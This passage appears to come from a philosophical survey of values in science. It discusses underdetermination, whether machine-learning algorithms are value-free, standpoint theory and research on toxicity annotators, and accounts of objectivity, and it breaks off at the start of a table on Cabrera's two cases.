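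Longino makes a similar point about simplicity. An economic theory that treats a household as one actor, with the interests of its head, is simpler than one that allows for conflict within the household. That does not make it more likely to be true unless there is reason to think the world is simple in this respect. The simpler theory also leaves out the other members of the household.

Longino claims that no criterion is a neutral sign of truth in every context, and her examples support this well. She does not say that the traditional criteria are always politically regressive, or that a novel theory may ignore the data. Her examples give less support for rejecting the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. A physicist who dismisses a perpetual-motion machine because it contradicts thermodynamics is relying on consistency, and has a great deal of evidence for thermodynamics.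 The same criterion can be reliable in physics but unreliable in the study of households, and it can have political effects even when nobody chose it for political reasons. Longino therefore shows that political values can enter through the choice of criteria, and that this is easy to miss when a field's accepted theories are doubtful.

### Whether a gap needs a moral value to fill it

Intemann (2005) shared Longino's political aims but made some of the sharpest criticisms of the argument. In *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science*, she accepts that there is a gap between evidence and theory but denies that it gives moral or political values a legitimate role in justifying theories. She considers three ways such values might fill the gap.

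Values might simply cause scientists to notice some things and overlook others. Gregory Pincus, who helped develop the contraceptive pill, wanted to limit population growth, and one critical study concluded that this led him to stress the pill's benefits and play down its risks. A colleague who cared more about women's health might have caught the problem. But a defender of the value-free ideal can agree that values can distort judgment and help expose distortions, since neither Pincus's values nor the colleague's are evidence about the pill.

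Scientists might instead use values to choose between theories that the evidence supports equally. Longino thought this was the situation with two accounts of human evolution, one centred on men hunting and the other on women gathering. A feminist might then accept the gathering account because it is politically useful. The philosopher Susan Haack objected that usefulness is a reason to want a theory accepted, but not to think it true. Similarly, a gardener who wants a tall seedling has no more reason than anyone else to predict a height of 7 centimetres.

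The last possibility is that values help determine what counts as evidence. That would refute the ideal, but Intemann argues that it does not follow from the gap. The gap shows that scientists need a further assumption, and a factual one may be enough. The gardener, for instance, can use what she knows about how seedlings grow.

Intemann thinks that critics of the ideal should look instead at what theories are about and what research is for. The concept of disease may already include a judgment about what is bad for people, in which case nobody can test a hypothesis about disease without making such judgments. The aim of a project may also depend on a moral value, as when researchers want a contraceptive that is good for the women who take it. These arguments concern particular kinds of research, so they don't show that moral values must enter all research.

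Elizabeth Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), also thinks the argument from underdetermination proves less than its proponents want it to. It establishes that scientists *may* let political values guide them, but gives no way to tell legitimate guidance from illegitimate. Her own test is that value judgments must not drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion.

### Johnson's extension to algorithms

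Like the gardener, a program that learns from examples has to draw conclusions about cases it hasn't seen from cases it has. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), begins with a 2018 survey in which 40% of respondents thought that algorithms can make decisions without human bias. She grants that the data reflect social patterns and that real engineers have to please their employers. But she thinks even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests couldn't build a value-free algorithm for real-world use, partly because of inductive risk and partly because of two arguments she draws from Longino.

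The *justification* argument concerns an engineer's reasons for choosing a model. Suppose the engineer chooses a model with a fixed form, such as a straight line, over one that can bend to fit the data, and gives simplicity as the reason. We can then ask why simplicity matters more here than flexibility. Johnson expects the answer to mention what the program is for and where people will use it, and those facts are partly social and political. If the engineer appeals to another epistemic value instead, that value needs defending too, and so on. Johnson suggests that the decision to stop asking at some point must be practical.

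Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, doubts that this regress leads to moral values. In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), he connects the regress to the problem of induction, David Hume's argument that any justification for inferring unobserved cases from observed ones assumes what it sets out to prove. If Hume is right, nothing ultimately justifies inductive assumptions, and that includes moral values.

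Johnson's *constitutive* argument is that an epistemic value can absorb the politics of its surroundings, regardless of anybody's reasons. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien. When US regulators approved it in 1992, the clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in how men's and women's bodies process the drug, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Two decades later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose, and many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies in the morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson traces the mistake to the value of simplicity. The trial researchers assumed one kind of body, which was male because their society treated men as the standard.

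One could object that the assumption was also false, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy had good reason to check it. The remedy for bad simplicity would then be better evidence, which a defender of the value-free ideal can also recommend. Johnson partly answers this objection. She concedes that the link between simplicity and male privilege is an accident of history, since a society that treated women as the standard would have produced the opposite error. But she thinks researchers must either favour men, favour women or sample both equally, and that each option corresponds to some social value.

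That seems right, but a choice can correspond to a value without depending on it. A researcher might sample both sexes only because doses differ between them, with no view about equality. The Ambien case shows that a choice that looks purely technical can involve a social assumption nobody examined, but not that every such choice must.

### No free lunch

Ravit Dotan hoped to avoid arguing from cases, because a critic can dismiss a case like Ambien as the work of imperfect scientists or as typical only of politically loaded fields. In the conference abstract *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, she explains that neither objection would work against a mathematical theorem, because the theorem applies to every method of learning from data.

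She uses the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a program has studied a hundred mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous and must now label two new ones. There are four possibilities: both are edible, both are poisonous, only the first is edible, or only the second is. Whatever the program answers, it will get both right in one of these cases, one right in two, and neither right in the last. If all four cases count equally, it averages one right out of two, the same as tossing a coin. The theorem generalises this result to all learning methods, which do equally well when averaged over every possible set of data.

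Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, draws her conclusion in roughly three steps:

1. Without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy cannot favour one hypothesis over another.
2. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, then need a justification that does not rely on accuracy, and it is hard to see what purely epistemic justification that could be.
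3. Non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to fill the gap.

Sterkenburg objects that counting all four cases equally assumes that the hundred known mushrooms are no guide to the new ones, which would make learning impossible. Versions of the theorem without this assumption prove only that every learning method will do badly in some possible situation. They still support Dotan's first step, because if no method works everywhere, each one relies on assumptions.

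He thinks she moves too quickly in the later steps. An engineer can assume that mushrooms of the same species are alike because this will probably make the program more accurate. This is Intemann's reply applied to machines. The theorem proves that assumptions are necessary, but all of them could be about mushrooms rather than values.

### The belief that machine learning needs no theory

The need for assumptions is still enough to refute the popular idea that, with enough data, AI can find patterns without relying on anyone's preconceptions. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, describe this idea as one side of a dispute over whether a scientific field's theories shape the machine-learning models that its researchers use. Mel Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls it the "theory-free ideal" and argues that it is both impossible and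 harmful.

Andrews uses "theory" broadly, for any prior knowledge or concept of the thing under study. A researcher needs some concept of a phenomenon even to count two observations as instances of it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes, is often cited as a triumph of machine learning, and Andrews shows how much biology its designers put into it. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together across related species, they may well touch when the chain folds, so the designers gave the system aligned sequences from related proteins. They also built its network for this one task and penalised predictions that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds.

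Andrews contrasts this with a popular way of plotting gene activity in single cells. Researchers compress data with a huge number of dimensions into a two-dimensional picture and look for clusters. They have promoted this method as free of human bias. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a known shape. The picture obscured the shape beyond recovery and showed groupings that did not exist.

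Algorithms therefore do more than report what is in the data, so it is wrong to call them neutral on that basis. But an assumption about how proteins fold is not a moral or political value, and Andrews deliberately takes no side on the value-free ideal.

### Reading handwritten digits

Sterkenburg accepts that values enter the design of learning algorithms, but thinks Johnson and Dotan overlook the epistemic reasons that also guide it. He divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and a set of assumptions about the subject.

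General rules can have an epistemic *justification*. One common rule is to choose, from a fixed collection of models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Mathematicians have proved that if the collection is limited enough, and there are enough examples drawn independently from the same source as future cases, the chosen model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the collection. This gives simplicity a better defence than Longino's economists had, because the guarantee requires a limited collection. But the guarantee is of little use if every model in the collection is bad.

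To get a good collection, the designer needs assumptions about the subject. These have an epistemic *motive*, in that engineers often adopt an assumption because they think it is true. Sterkenburg takes the distinction between motive and justification from work on reasons for action. A politician who owns a nursing home might vote for better care for the elderly because it will make him money, but justify his vote by saying that the present system is unfair. Similarly, we can ask why engineers adopted an assumption without settling whether anything ultimately justifies it.

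His example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. They trained a neural network on digits from zip codes on mail handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. Each image was a 16 by 16 grid of grey pixels, and the network had to label it from 0 to 9. In principle a network could treat every pixel as unrelated to its neighbours, but the designers knew that small local features such as edges combine into digits, that a detector useful in one corner of an image is probably useful in another, and that a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. They built these facts, none of which is a moral or political claim, into the network's structure. This left fewer numbers to adjust and so made the network more likely to work on new handwriting.

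Other choices had weaker epistemic support. The natural way to score the network is to count its mistakes, but the training method makes small adjustments and needs a score that changes smoothly, so the designers minimised a squared error instead. They also had to choose the network's starting weights. Accuracy alone did not determine these choices, and the designers made them partly on the basis of convenience and how much computation was needed. Sterkenburg calls these judgments non-epistemic but leaves open whether they belong with the ethical and social values Johnson has in mind. If they do not, the learning step Sterkenburg examined may have contained no moral or political judgment.

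He does not think this makes the program value-free. People decided that reading zip codes was worth automating, which could replace the workers who did it, and that mail from Buffalo was representative enough. The designers reported that the network failed on some writing styles that were missing from its training data. We also cannot always separate such decisions from the learning step, because how to score mistakes depends partly on what the program is for. A score that treats all misread digits alike ignores the fact that a wrong first digit can send a letter to another part of the country, while a wrong last digit may only send it to the next town.

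The mathematical guarantee is also less useful for today's much larger networks. They often perform well on new cases even though their collections of possible models are far too big for the classical theory, and Sterkenburg notes that theorists do not yet fully understand why. The networks' designers therefore have less proof to rely on when they choose between methods.

Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic judgments are inevitable in practice. One program from 1989 can't establish that for every system, but probably every working product was built for a purpose and trained on data that somebody selected and judged good enough to use. Underdetermination has little to do with why these judgments are inevitable, though. In the 1989 program, facts about shapes filled much of the gap between the Buffalo digits and everyone else's, and social and commercial values entered mainly because people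 wanted their mail sorted.

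## Standpoint theory and the social position of the knower

If one researcher makes an odd assumption, colleagues who repeat the work will often get a different result and ask why, but an assumption they all share won't look odd to any of them. This seems to have happened among the researchers who took it for granted that one dose of Ambien would suit both sexes.

Standpoint theory is the view that social position shapes what people can know, and that critical inquiry starting from marginalised lives can reveal what others miss. Feminist sociologists, political theorists and philosophers developed it from the 1970s onwards. It is partly an account of who is likely to notice an assumption that a whole field shares.

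### From Hegel's slave to strong objectivity

Hegel argued that we understand the relation between master and slave better from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and later Georg Lukács thought the same about workers and the owners of capital. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended the argument to women. She claimed that if two groups lead materially opposed lives, "the vision of each will represent an inversion of the other", and that the rulers' vision is the distorted one. The philosophy blog post *the self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (Love of All Wisdom, 2025) treats this as the core claim of standpoint theory.

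Hartsock used "material life" mainly to mean work. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, illustrates the point with an argument from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the cleaning and the care of children, the old and the sick, which left men in the ruling groups free for abstract work. The better the women did this work, the less the men noticed that it was work, and it came to seem natural. A sociologist who starts from the women's daily lives will ask why these jobs fall to women and what the economy gains from it, questions that a sociologist who starts from the men's daily lives would probably miss.

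Hartsock thought that the wrongs of an economic system are not obvious even to its victims, who have to organise politically and analyse their situation before they can see it properly. In her view, cleaning a house is not enough to reveal how a society works.

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway criticised the claim to see the world from no particular position, which she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this ideal using Thomas Nagel's term, the "view from nowhere". A tree looks taller as you walk towards it, but its height stays the same. On this ideal, science should describe the tree's height, not how it looks from any one place. One of Haraway's examples is a set of magazine photographs of the outer planets, which looked like simple records but which technicians had assembled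 and coloured from digital signals.

Haraway argued that people should say where they are looking from and answer for the claims they make from there. She did not conclude that the photographs were false. She rejected the relativist view that every position is as good as any other, calling it another god trick because a relativist also claims to stand everywhere at once. She thought the powerless were more likely to see through the trick, but warned against romanticising them, since their standpoints are not "innocent" either.

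Harding argued that repeating an experiment exposes values that differ between researchers but not values they all hold, and that members of a profession that has kept out most women and black people are likely to share many values. She concluded that the usual idea of objectivity is too weak. Her alternative, *strong objectivity*, requires researchers to examine themselves and their society as critically as they examine their subject, and to begin from the lives of people whom their community has marginalised.

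According to Harding, research questions should come from the lives of marginalized people. The answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of policymakers. Anybody can do the research, she argues, noting that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker.

Some feminist scientists thought this went too far. They regarded sexist results as bad science that more careful use of existing methods would correct. Harding agreed that carelessness was part of the problem. But existing methods mostly test hypotheses already formulated, so they do little to test the choice of problem or the concepts used to state it.

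Harding also made the bolder claim that values which advance democracy have systematically produced less distorted beliefs than other values. A few good examples can't establish such a broad generalisation. Haraway, responding to Harding's earlier work, wished Harding had spent more time remembering that scientific and social revolutions have not always liberated people.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

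Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, separates three claims, building on Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*. They are roughly these:

- *Situated knowledge*: people's social position shapes and limits what they know.
- *Advantage*: on some questions, people in a marginalised position can know more, or know better, than people in a dominant one.
- *Achievement*: people reach a standpoint through critical and political work, and nobody has one by birth.

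Milanovich borrows an example from the philosopher Briana Toole. Elsabeth and Janie have classes on the top floors of a college building. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she has to wait for the lift and then for somebody to open a door that has no automatic button. When the college sends out a survey on accessibility, Elsabeth lists what is wrong and how to fix it, while Janie writes that things seem fine to her.

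Both answers depend on how the two students get around, and Elsabeth's is the better one. That is enough for situated knowledge and an advantage, but Milanovich does not think Elsabeth has a standpoint yet. To reach one, she would have to work out with other people why the building is like this and how her position relates to theirs. She might discover that trans students want some of the same changes to the bathrooms. An assistant who went everywhere with her would gradually notice the same things she does, so none of this depends on anything essential about her body.

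The advantage also has limits. In Wylie's example, factory workers near the Mexican border know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but they may have no way of knowing why the owners moved the factory there from West Virginia.

Achievement is the most disputed of the three claims. Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, would drop it. Milanovich reports Bright's worry that "achieving" a standpoint can turn out to mean agreeing with people who have humanities PhDs. Bright proposes instead that a group's standpoint on a question is the view that would win a majority vote among its affected members.

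Bright's case for trusting that vote relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each voter has the same probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the voters make up their minds independently. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.6, this comes to 0.648, slightly better than one voter alone. With 101 such voters it is about 0.98. But the theorem also implies that if *p* is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

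Milanovich objects that propaganda, advertising and internalised shame can mislead marginalised people as they can anyone else, and that a leader who merely represents the majority could not challenge the result. In the theorem's terms, such influences can push *p* below a half or make everyone go wrong together. This seems a serious problem for Bright, but his account is much easier to apply. A researcher can at least poll a group, whereas Milanovich concedes that standpoint theorists disagree about what people must do to achieve a standpoint.

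### Who domesticated the sunflower

Thousands of years ago, people in the eastern woodlands of North America domesticated several local plants, including sunflowers and gourds. In a 1991 chapter, the archaeologists Patty Jo Watson and Mary Kennedy examined whom their colleagues credited with this. Archaeologists generally assumed that women had gathered the wild plants and later tended the gardens, but two explanations of the step in between did not credit women with any innovation. In one leading explanation, the plants more or less domesticated themselves in the disturbed soil around camps. In another, male shamans brought about domestication because they used gourds in rituals.

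Without excavating anything new, Watson and Kennedy pointed out that the accounts fitted badly with assumptions their colleagues already made. They argued that the women who knew the plants best had probably played an active part.

Other archaeologists did find new evidence. An article by Wylie and Lynn Hankinson Nelson, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, describes how attention to gender led researchers to study netting, basketry and skeletal remains in new ways, and how this led them to re-examine established hypotheses.

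Wylie links the growth of this research to who was entering the profession, since much of it came from the first generations of archaeologists in which women made up more than 20%. But she also reports that nearly half of the attendees at the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. She argues that being a woman in a very masculine field made some of them notice questions about gender but also discouraged them from becoming feminists. Some later became feminists through their research on gender.

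This supports the claim of advantage better than the claim of achievement, since many of these archaeologists seem to have had the social position without the politics. The case also concerns only who noticed the gap. Once Watson and Kennedy had pointed it out, any archaeologist of either sex could check it. A defender of the value-free ideal can welcome the episode, because nobody accepted a conclusion on political grounds. Harding would answer that the ideal doesn't help with the earlier problem, that a field full of competent people had missed the gap. The women's arrival also coincided with other changes in archaeology, so the case can't show how much of the new work their position explains.

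### Essentialism and the bias paradox

Critics often accuse standpoint theorists of essentialism, the assumption that all women share some nature that gives them special knowledge. Wylie doubts that anyone advocating the theory ever held this view. She allows that Hartsock came closest by using a psychoanalytic theory of childhood to explain how people absorb gender roles. Harding had objected to that part of Hartsock's account in 1986, noting that the traits supposedly typical of women closely resembled traits that advocates of a pan-African world view claimed for African men as well.

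Giving up essentialism creates a different difficulty, because women who do not share a nature may not share a standpoint either. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins and others responded by describing separate standpoints, such as that of black women who worked as servants in white households. But one could keep dividing groups until each standpoint belonged to one person. Love of All Wisdom makes the related complaint that the theory was plausible because of its Marxist account of opposed material lives, which later versions dropped without replacing. This is a fair criticism of any claim that marginalised people know better in general. It has less force in Elsabeth's case, because her knowledge of the door does not depend on a theory of history.

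In 1993, the philosopher Louise Antony named the best-known puzzle the *bias paradox*. Feminists had criticised male scientists for being partial. But if everyone is partial, that is hardly a criticism, and nobody has a neutral position from which to judge one partial view better than another. Longino, who looks for objectivity in a community's norms for handling criticism, and the political theorist Susan Hekman both raised a similar objection.

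Antony's own answer was that some biases help people find the truth and others mislead them, and that we can learn through research which are which. For instance, a birdwatcher's bias toward expecting local species helps them identify more birds correctly. The philosopher Kristina Rolin replied that the paradox assumes a standard of impartiality must rest on beliefs with no social origin. In practice, people accept some beliefs by default and can use them as a standard until somebody gives a reason to doubt them.

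Wylie replies by treating objectivity as a set of virtues of claims, such as fit with the evidence, consistency and explanatory power. Personal detachment is neither necessary for these virtues nor enough to guarantee them. A politically engaged researcher may do better on them than a detached one, and we can check by examining the work.

That is a good answer when both sides accept the same checks. Elsabeth and Janie, for example, can settle their disagreement by looking at the door. The answer is weaker when the dispute is about the checks themselves, as with Longino's doubts about consistency and simplicity.

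### How much evidence there is for an advantage

Susan Haack thought, contrary to standpoint theorists, that oppression puts people at a disadvantage as knowers, because oppressors often control what information reaches them. Uma Narayan, who is sympathetic to standpoint theory, grants much of this. She says oppressed people know everyday life under oppression better than others do, but often lack the education needed to explain its causes.

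Cassandra Pinnick, another critic, complained that nobody had tested Harding's claim about which research does better, and she asked for data. Wylie thinks only case-by-case empirical research can establish which positions help with which questions. This is sensible, but it concedes a lot to Pinnick. Feminist philosophers have described several convincing cases, but they naturally chose ones in which the newcomers were right. To support a general claim, someone would have to compare many projects, including those in which a new perspective didn't help.

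*Standpoint Then and Now* describes a more modest reading, in which a standpoint is a set of beliefs and skills that help a group reach its social and political goals. The paper presents this reading as closer to the early Marxist versions. It would be easier to demonstrate, but it is open to Haack's other objection, that a useful belief may still be false.

### People who label text

Developers pay people to label text, for example as toxic or harmless. A model trained on the labels can then screen comments or filter the text that goes into a language model. If social position shapes judgment, it matters who does the labelling.

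In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people of varied backgrounds and politics to rate the toxicity of posts that were hostile to black people, written in African American English, or vulgar. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call the anti-black posts toxic and more likely to call the posts in African American English toxic. Their differences from other raters therefore depended on the kind of post, not just on how strict they were overall.

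A difference between group averages may be a poor guide to any one member of the group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps a model predict their individual labels. The researchers compared three models using 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans had given to 22,360 online comments. The first model learned each rater's habits from that rater's own labels. The second added a component shared by all raters of the same gender or, in separate runs, the same age band, education or sexual orientation. The third had the same extra component, but the researchers assigned raters at random to groups of the same sizes.

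These are the average scores for gender, on a scale where 100 is perfect prediction:

| Raters | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

Real groups were no more useful than random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar.

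The comparison was demanding because the first model had already seen many of each rater's decisions. Once you know how someone labelled a dozen or more comments, learning that she is a woman may add very little. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that knowing a rater's group can still help predict their labels when none of their earlier decisions are available. They also note that the comments in their data covered toxicity in general, and that a rater's group might matter more for posts about that group. Their language model was small, but in 2025 Orlikowski and other colleagues trained larger ones on five labelling tasks and again found that the models learned mostly about individuals and little about demographics.

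*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that group differences are real but small. It analyzed several sets of safety ratings with a statistical model that gives each rater a general tendency to rate high or low. Adding demographics improved the model's fit on all but two datasets, though it reduced the variation between raters by only 5.25% on average. That figure may understate the influence of groups whose members are strict about some posts and lenient about others, like Sap's conservative raters.

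*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports on about 3,000 labels for social media posts about US elections. The strongest link was between raters' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For hate speech, the link with ideology was 0.17, and Republicans used that label more than other groups. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a rater's background makes the "offensive" label more or less likely, but not by how much, because those estimates were unstable.

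These studies give some support to the claim that knowledge is situated, since people's judgments vary with their beliefs and, more weakly, with their demographic group. The weak demographic effects are not strong evidence against the claim because, as Milanovich points out, a social position is not the same as a demographic category. Night-shift workers share a position, as do people who depend on buses, but a form that asks only for age and gender will miss both. However, this defence would make the claim untestable unless researchers measured social positions directly.

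Toxicity labels cannot show that any group of raters has an epistemic advantage. A researcher would first need to know which labels are correct, and people disagree about what should count as toxic partly because they disagree about values. Some narrower questions do have answers. For example, a researcher could ask raters what a post in African American English means and compare their answers with the writer's own explanation.

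The claim that a standpoint is achieved through critical work is harder still to test, because a rater's demographic details don't show whether the rater has done any. Zeerak Waseem came closer in 2016 by comparing labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from ordinary online workers. The activists called fewer posts hate speech, and models trained on their labels performed better. The models may have performed better only because the activists' labels were more consistent, and therefore easier to learn from.

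Even if some raters do have an advantage, majority voting, the usual way of combining labels, can erase it. Suppose one rater in ten belongs to a group that recognises a particular insult, and five randomly chosen raters label each comment. Members of that group will be in the majority by number on fewer than one comment in a hundred.

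## Accounts of objectivity that leave room for values

If the critics of the value-free ideal are right, moral and political values sometimes belong in a scientist's judgment of the evidence. But a researcher who hides deaths in a drug trial is also acting on a value, usually profit. Anyone who gives up the ideal still has to explain why that researcher is wrong, and what "objective" can mean if some values are allowed.

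### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Douglas argues that when scientists weigh evidence, they may use values to help decide how much is enough, which she calls an *indirect role* for values. They may not treat values as evidence or use them to cancel out unwelcome evidence, which would be a *direct role*.

A regulator might want to be 99% sure, rather than 95% sure, that a sleeping pill is safe in pregnancy, because a mistake could harm a child. Here a value plays an indirect role by raising the amount of evidence required. If another regulator concluded that the pill is safe because pregnant women deserve a good night's sleep, a value would play a direct role. The cautious regulator will approve the pill once the trials are good enough, while the other has no reason to change that conclusion whatever the trials find.

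In practice, the direct and indirect roles of values can be hard to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of an objection by Kevin Elliott. Suppose a toxicologist dreads approving a harmful pill, so she picks a statistical model that tends to find harm. She can say she has only demanded stronger evidence that the pill is safe. But if the model finds harm in almost any data, she has decided the result in advance. We could ask her whether she picked the model before seeing the data, and what results would have cleared the pill. If she can describe some realistic ones, her values probably still play an indirect role. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and outsiders can apply it only if she kept records.

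Hoyningen-Huene thinks that values in the indirect role don't harm objectivity, because they can only raise the standard of evidence. His main example, which Rudner also used, is the first atomic bomb. When physicists first discussed whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, none of them put the chance above about one in three million. Normally that would have been enough certainty, but everyone on Earth was at stake, so their moral values led them to check their physics more carefully.

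The claim that values *only* raise the standard of evidence assumes that scientists can withhold judgment. If they have to choose between two answers, requiring more evidence for one means requiring less for the other. A regulator who must be 95% sure that a pill is safe will keep it off the market over a 6% chance of harm. Hoyningen-Huene could reply that the regulator has declined to call the pill safe without accepting that it is dangerous. But a pathologist who has to label a slide either cancerous or healthy can't withhold judgment.

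### Eight senses or one

Douglas thinks that scientists can drop value-freedom and still have plenty of objectivity left. She distinguishes eight senses of the word that people can actually check:

- *Manipulable*: people can reliably use the thing as a tool, as they use electrons to produce images in an electron microscope.
- *Convergent*: independent methods lead to the same result.
- *Detached*: nobody has used values in place of evidence.
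- *Value-free*: nobody has used non-epistemic values at all.
- *Value-neutral*: where a judgment needs some value, the researcher takes a position in the middle of the dispute.
- *Procedural*: anyone who follows the procedure gets the same outcome, as in marking a multiple-choice exam. This is close to mechanical objectivity.
- *Concordant*: independent observers agree without having discussed the matter.
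- *Interactive*: a suitable group of people argues the matter out and reaches agreement.

Of the eight senses of objectivity, she rejects only the value-free one as an ideal. The other seven don't all apply everywhere. Climate scientists, for example, can't test a theory by manipulating the whole climate, so they rely on convergence. She also limits the value-neutral sense to disputes that are still open, because a middle position is not a good one when the values at one end of the range are racist or sexist.

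The same data can be objective in a given sense on one question but not on another. The three readings of the dioxin slides, for instance, were concordant about whether the higher doses caused more tumours, but not about how many rats had them.

Hoyningen-Huene objects that Douglas has listed ways of checking for objectivity, not meanings of the word. He compares objectivity to length. We measure very short and very long distances by different procedures, but we don't conclude that each measures its own kind of length. Similarly, when two newspapers with different outlooks give the same account of an event, their agreement makes it more likely that neither has distorted it, but it is only an indicator, because both papers might share a prejudice.

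His view makes it easier to say what has gone wrong in a field where everyone agrees and everyone is biased. Their agreement is a sign of objectivity, but the field isn't objective. Douglas left out any sense of objectivity that refers to the world apart from human thought, because nobody can check a claim against the world directly. But he also needs indicators to judge a particular case, so he and Douglas would probably run much the same checks on a drug trial.

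### Guarding against our own failings

Koskinen (2020), in *Objectivity in contexts*, tries to unite the different senses of objectivity without referring to the world as it is apart from us. On her account, to call something objective is to say that we rely on it, and that others safely can too, because someone has averted, or at least reduced, the important risks of error that come from our own imperfections. A method can't betray us, only disappoint us, so she writes of relying on it rather than trusting it.

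Not every error is a failure of objectivity. Koskinen imagines a researcher who overlooks relevant data out of ignorance and includes them as soon as somebody points them out. That researcher made a mistake, but it would be odd to complain of a lack of objectivity. The complaint fits persistent failings, such as prejudice or a bias that a whole field shares.

Different failings need different precautions. Replacing one anthropologist with another will expose a personal quirk, but not an assumption that all anthropologists bring from their own culture. Many anthropologists therefore decline to judge whether the beliefs they study are true. Koskinen thinks this protects fairly well against a shared bias towards one's own culture, but only if the researchers' ideas are distant enough from those of the people they study.

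Values enter Koskinen's account through the word "important". She doesn't say which risks are important, and she accepts that researchers may disagree about this partly because their values differ. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a trial, including who paid for it, and still disagree about whether it is objective. This may accurately describe how people use the word "objective", but it gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Hoyningen-Huene also thinks Koskinen has the order wrong. In his view, we rely on a report because it is free of distortion, and our reliance is not part of what makes it objective.

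### A community that takes criticism

Helen Longino, whose doubts about simplicity and consistency came up earlier, looks for objectivity in communities more than in individual scientists. Nobody can list all of their own assumptions, but people who don't share them can often spot them. She proposed four norms, and a community is more objective the better it meets them:

- *Venues*: there are recognised public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
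- *Uptake*: members respond to criticism and over time change their views because of it. Tolerating critics is not enough.
- *Public standards*: critics and defenders appeal to some shared standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- *Tempered equality of intellectual authority*: an argument's influence depends on its merits and not on the speaker's power. The equality is "tempered" because people differ in what they know.

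Individual scientists can keep their values under these norms, as long as others can find and challenge those values. Unlike Harding's strong objectivity, the norms do not treat any social group's perspective as a privileged starting point.

The panel that reread the dioxin slides for the paper industry illustrates how much this kind of objectivity depends on who takes part. The members disagreed, so there was some criticism, but they were all pathologists. Douglas asks how diverse the group should be, what expertise it needs and what counts as agreement. It is just as hard to decide when a criticism has been answered. A company with a product to protect can raise objections faster than anyone can address them, and then complain that scientists are ignoring its objections.

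### The new demarcation problem

Philosophers of science spent much of the twentieth century on the "demarcation problem" of how to tell science from non-science. In *The new demarcation problem* (2022), Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt gave that name to the task of distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influences of values in science. They thought philosophers should work on this instead of continuing to debate the value-free ideal.

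Cabrera's *A Rawlsian Solution to the New Demarcation Problem* gives two cases that show why it is hard to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of values in science. In one, a scientist fakes data to promote gender equality. The value is good, but the scientist has let it replace the evidence. In the other, a scientist demands little evidence for a conclusion because a mistake would hurt only a racial minority, while the opposite mistake would hurt the scientist's own, dominant group. Here the value is terrible, but it has only an indirect role. Douglas would condemn the second scientist too, since she thinks people have rightly rejected racist values, but that is a moral judgment that doesn't follow from her rule about the roles values may play.

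Holman and Wilholt classify the proposed solutions by the source of legitimacy each relies on. One proposal is for scientists to disclose the values behind their judgments, which Douglas argues lets others see why they disagree. How useful this is depends on what readers do with the information, which experimenters have begun to study. Scientists also can't disclose values they haven't noticed. For example, the researchers who tested Ambien at one dose for both sexes probably wouldn't have declared a preference for men.

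Other philosophers want scientists to use values that the public endorses. Philip Kitcher has proposed that panels of citizens, similar to juries, help govern science. This would take the choice of values away from unelected experts, but a majority can be prejudiced. Cabrera prefers a test from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own race, sex, wealth or religion. Someone who might belong to the minority would not agree to let that group bear all the risk.

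Wilholt's earlier work relies on shared conventions. He described one kind of bias as breaking a research community's conventional standards in order to reach a particular result. If everyone keeps to the same standards, a reader in another country can use a result without asking what the researchers wanted. A convention may contain a value judgment, as the 5% significance level does, but nobody adjusted it to suit the particular study. The weakness of this account is that a whole field can share a bad convention.

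The table applies each proposal, taken alone, to Cabrera's two cases.

| Proposal | Faking data for equality | Putting the risk on a minority |
|---|---|---|
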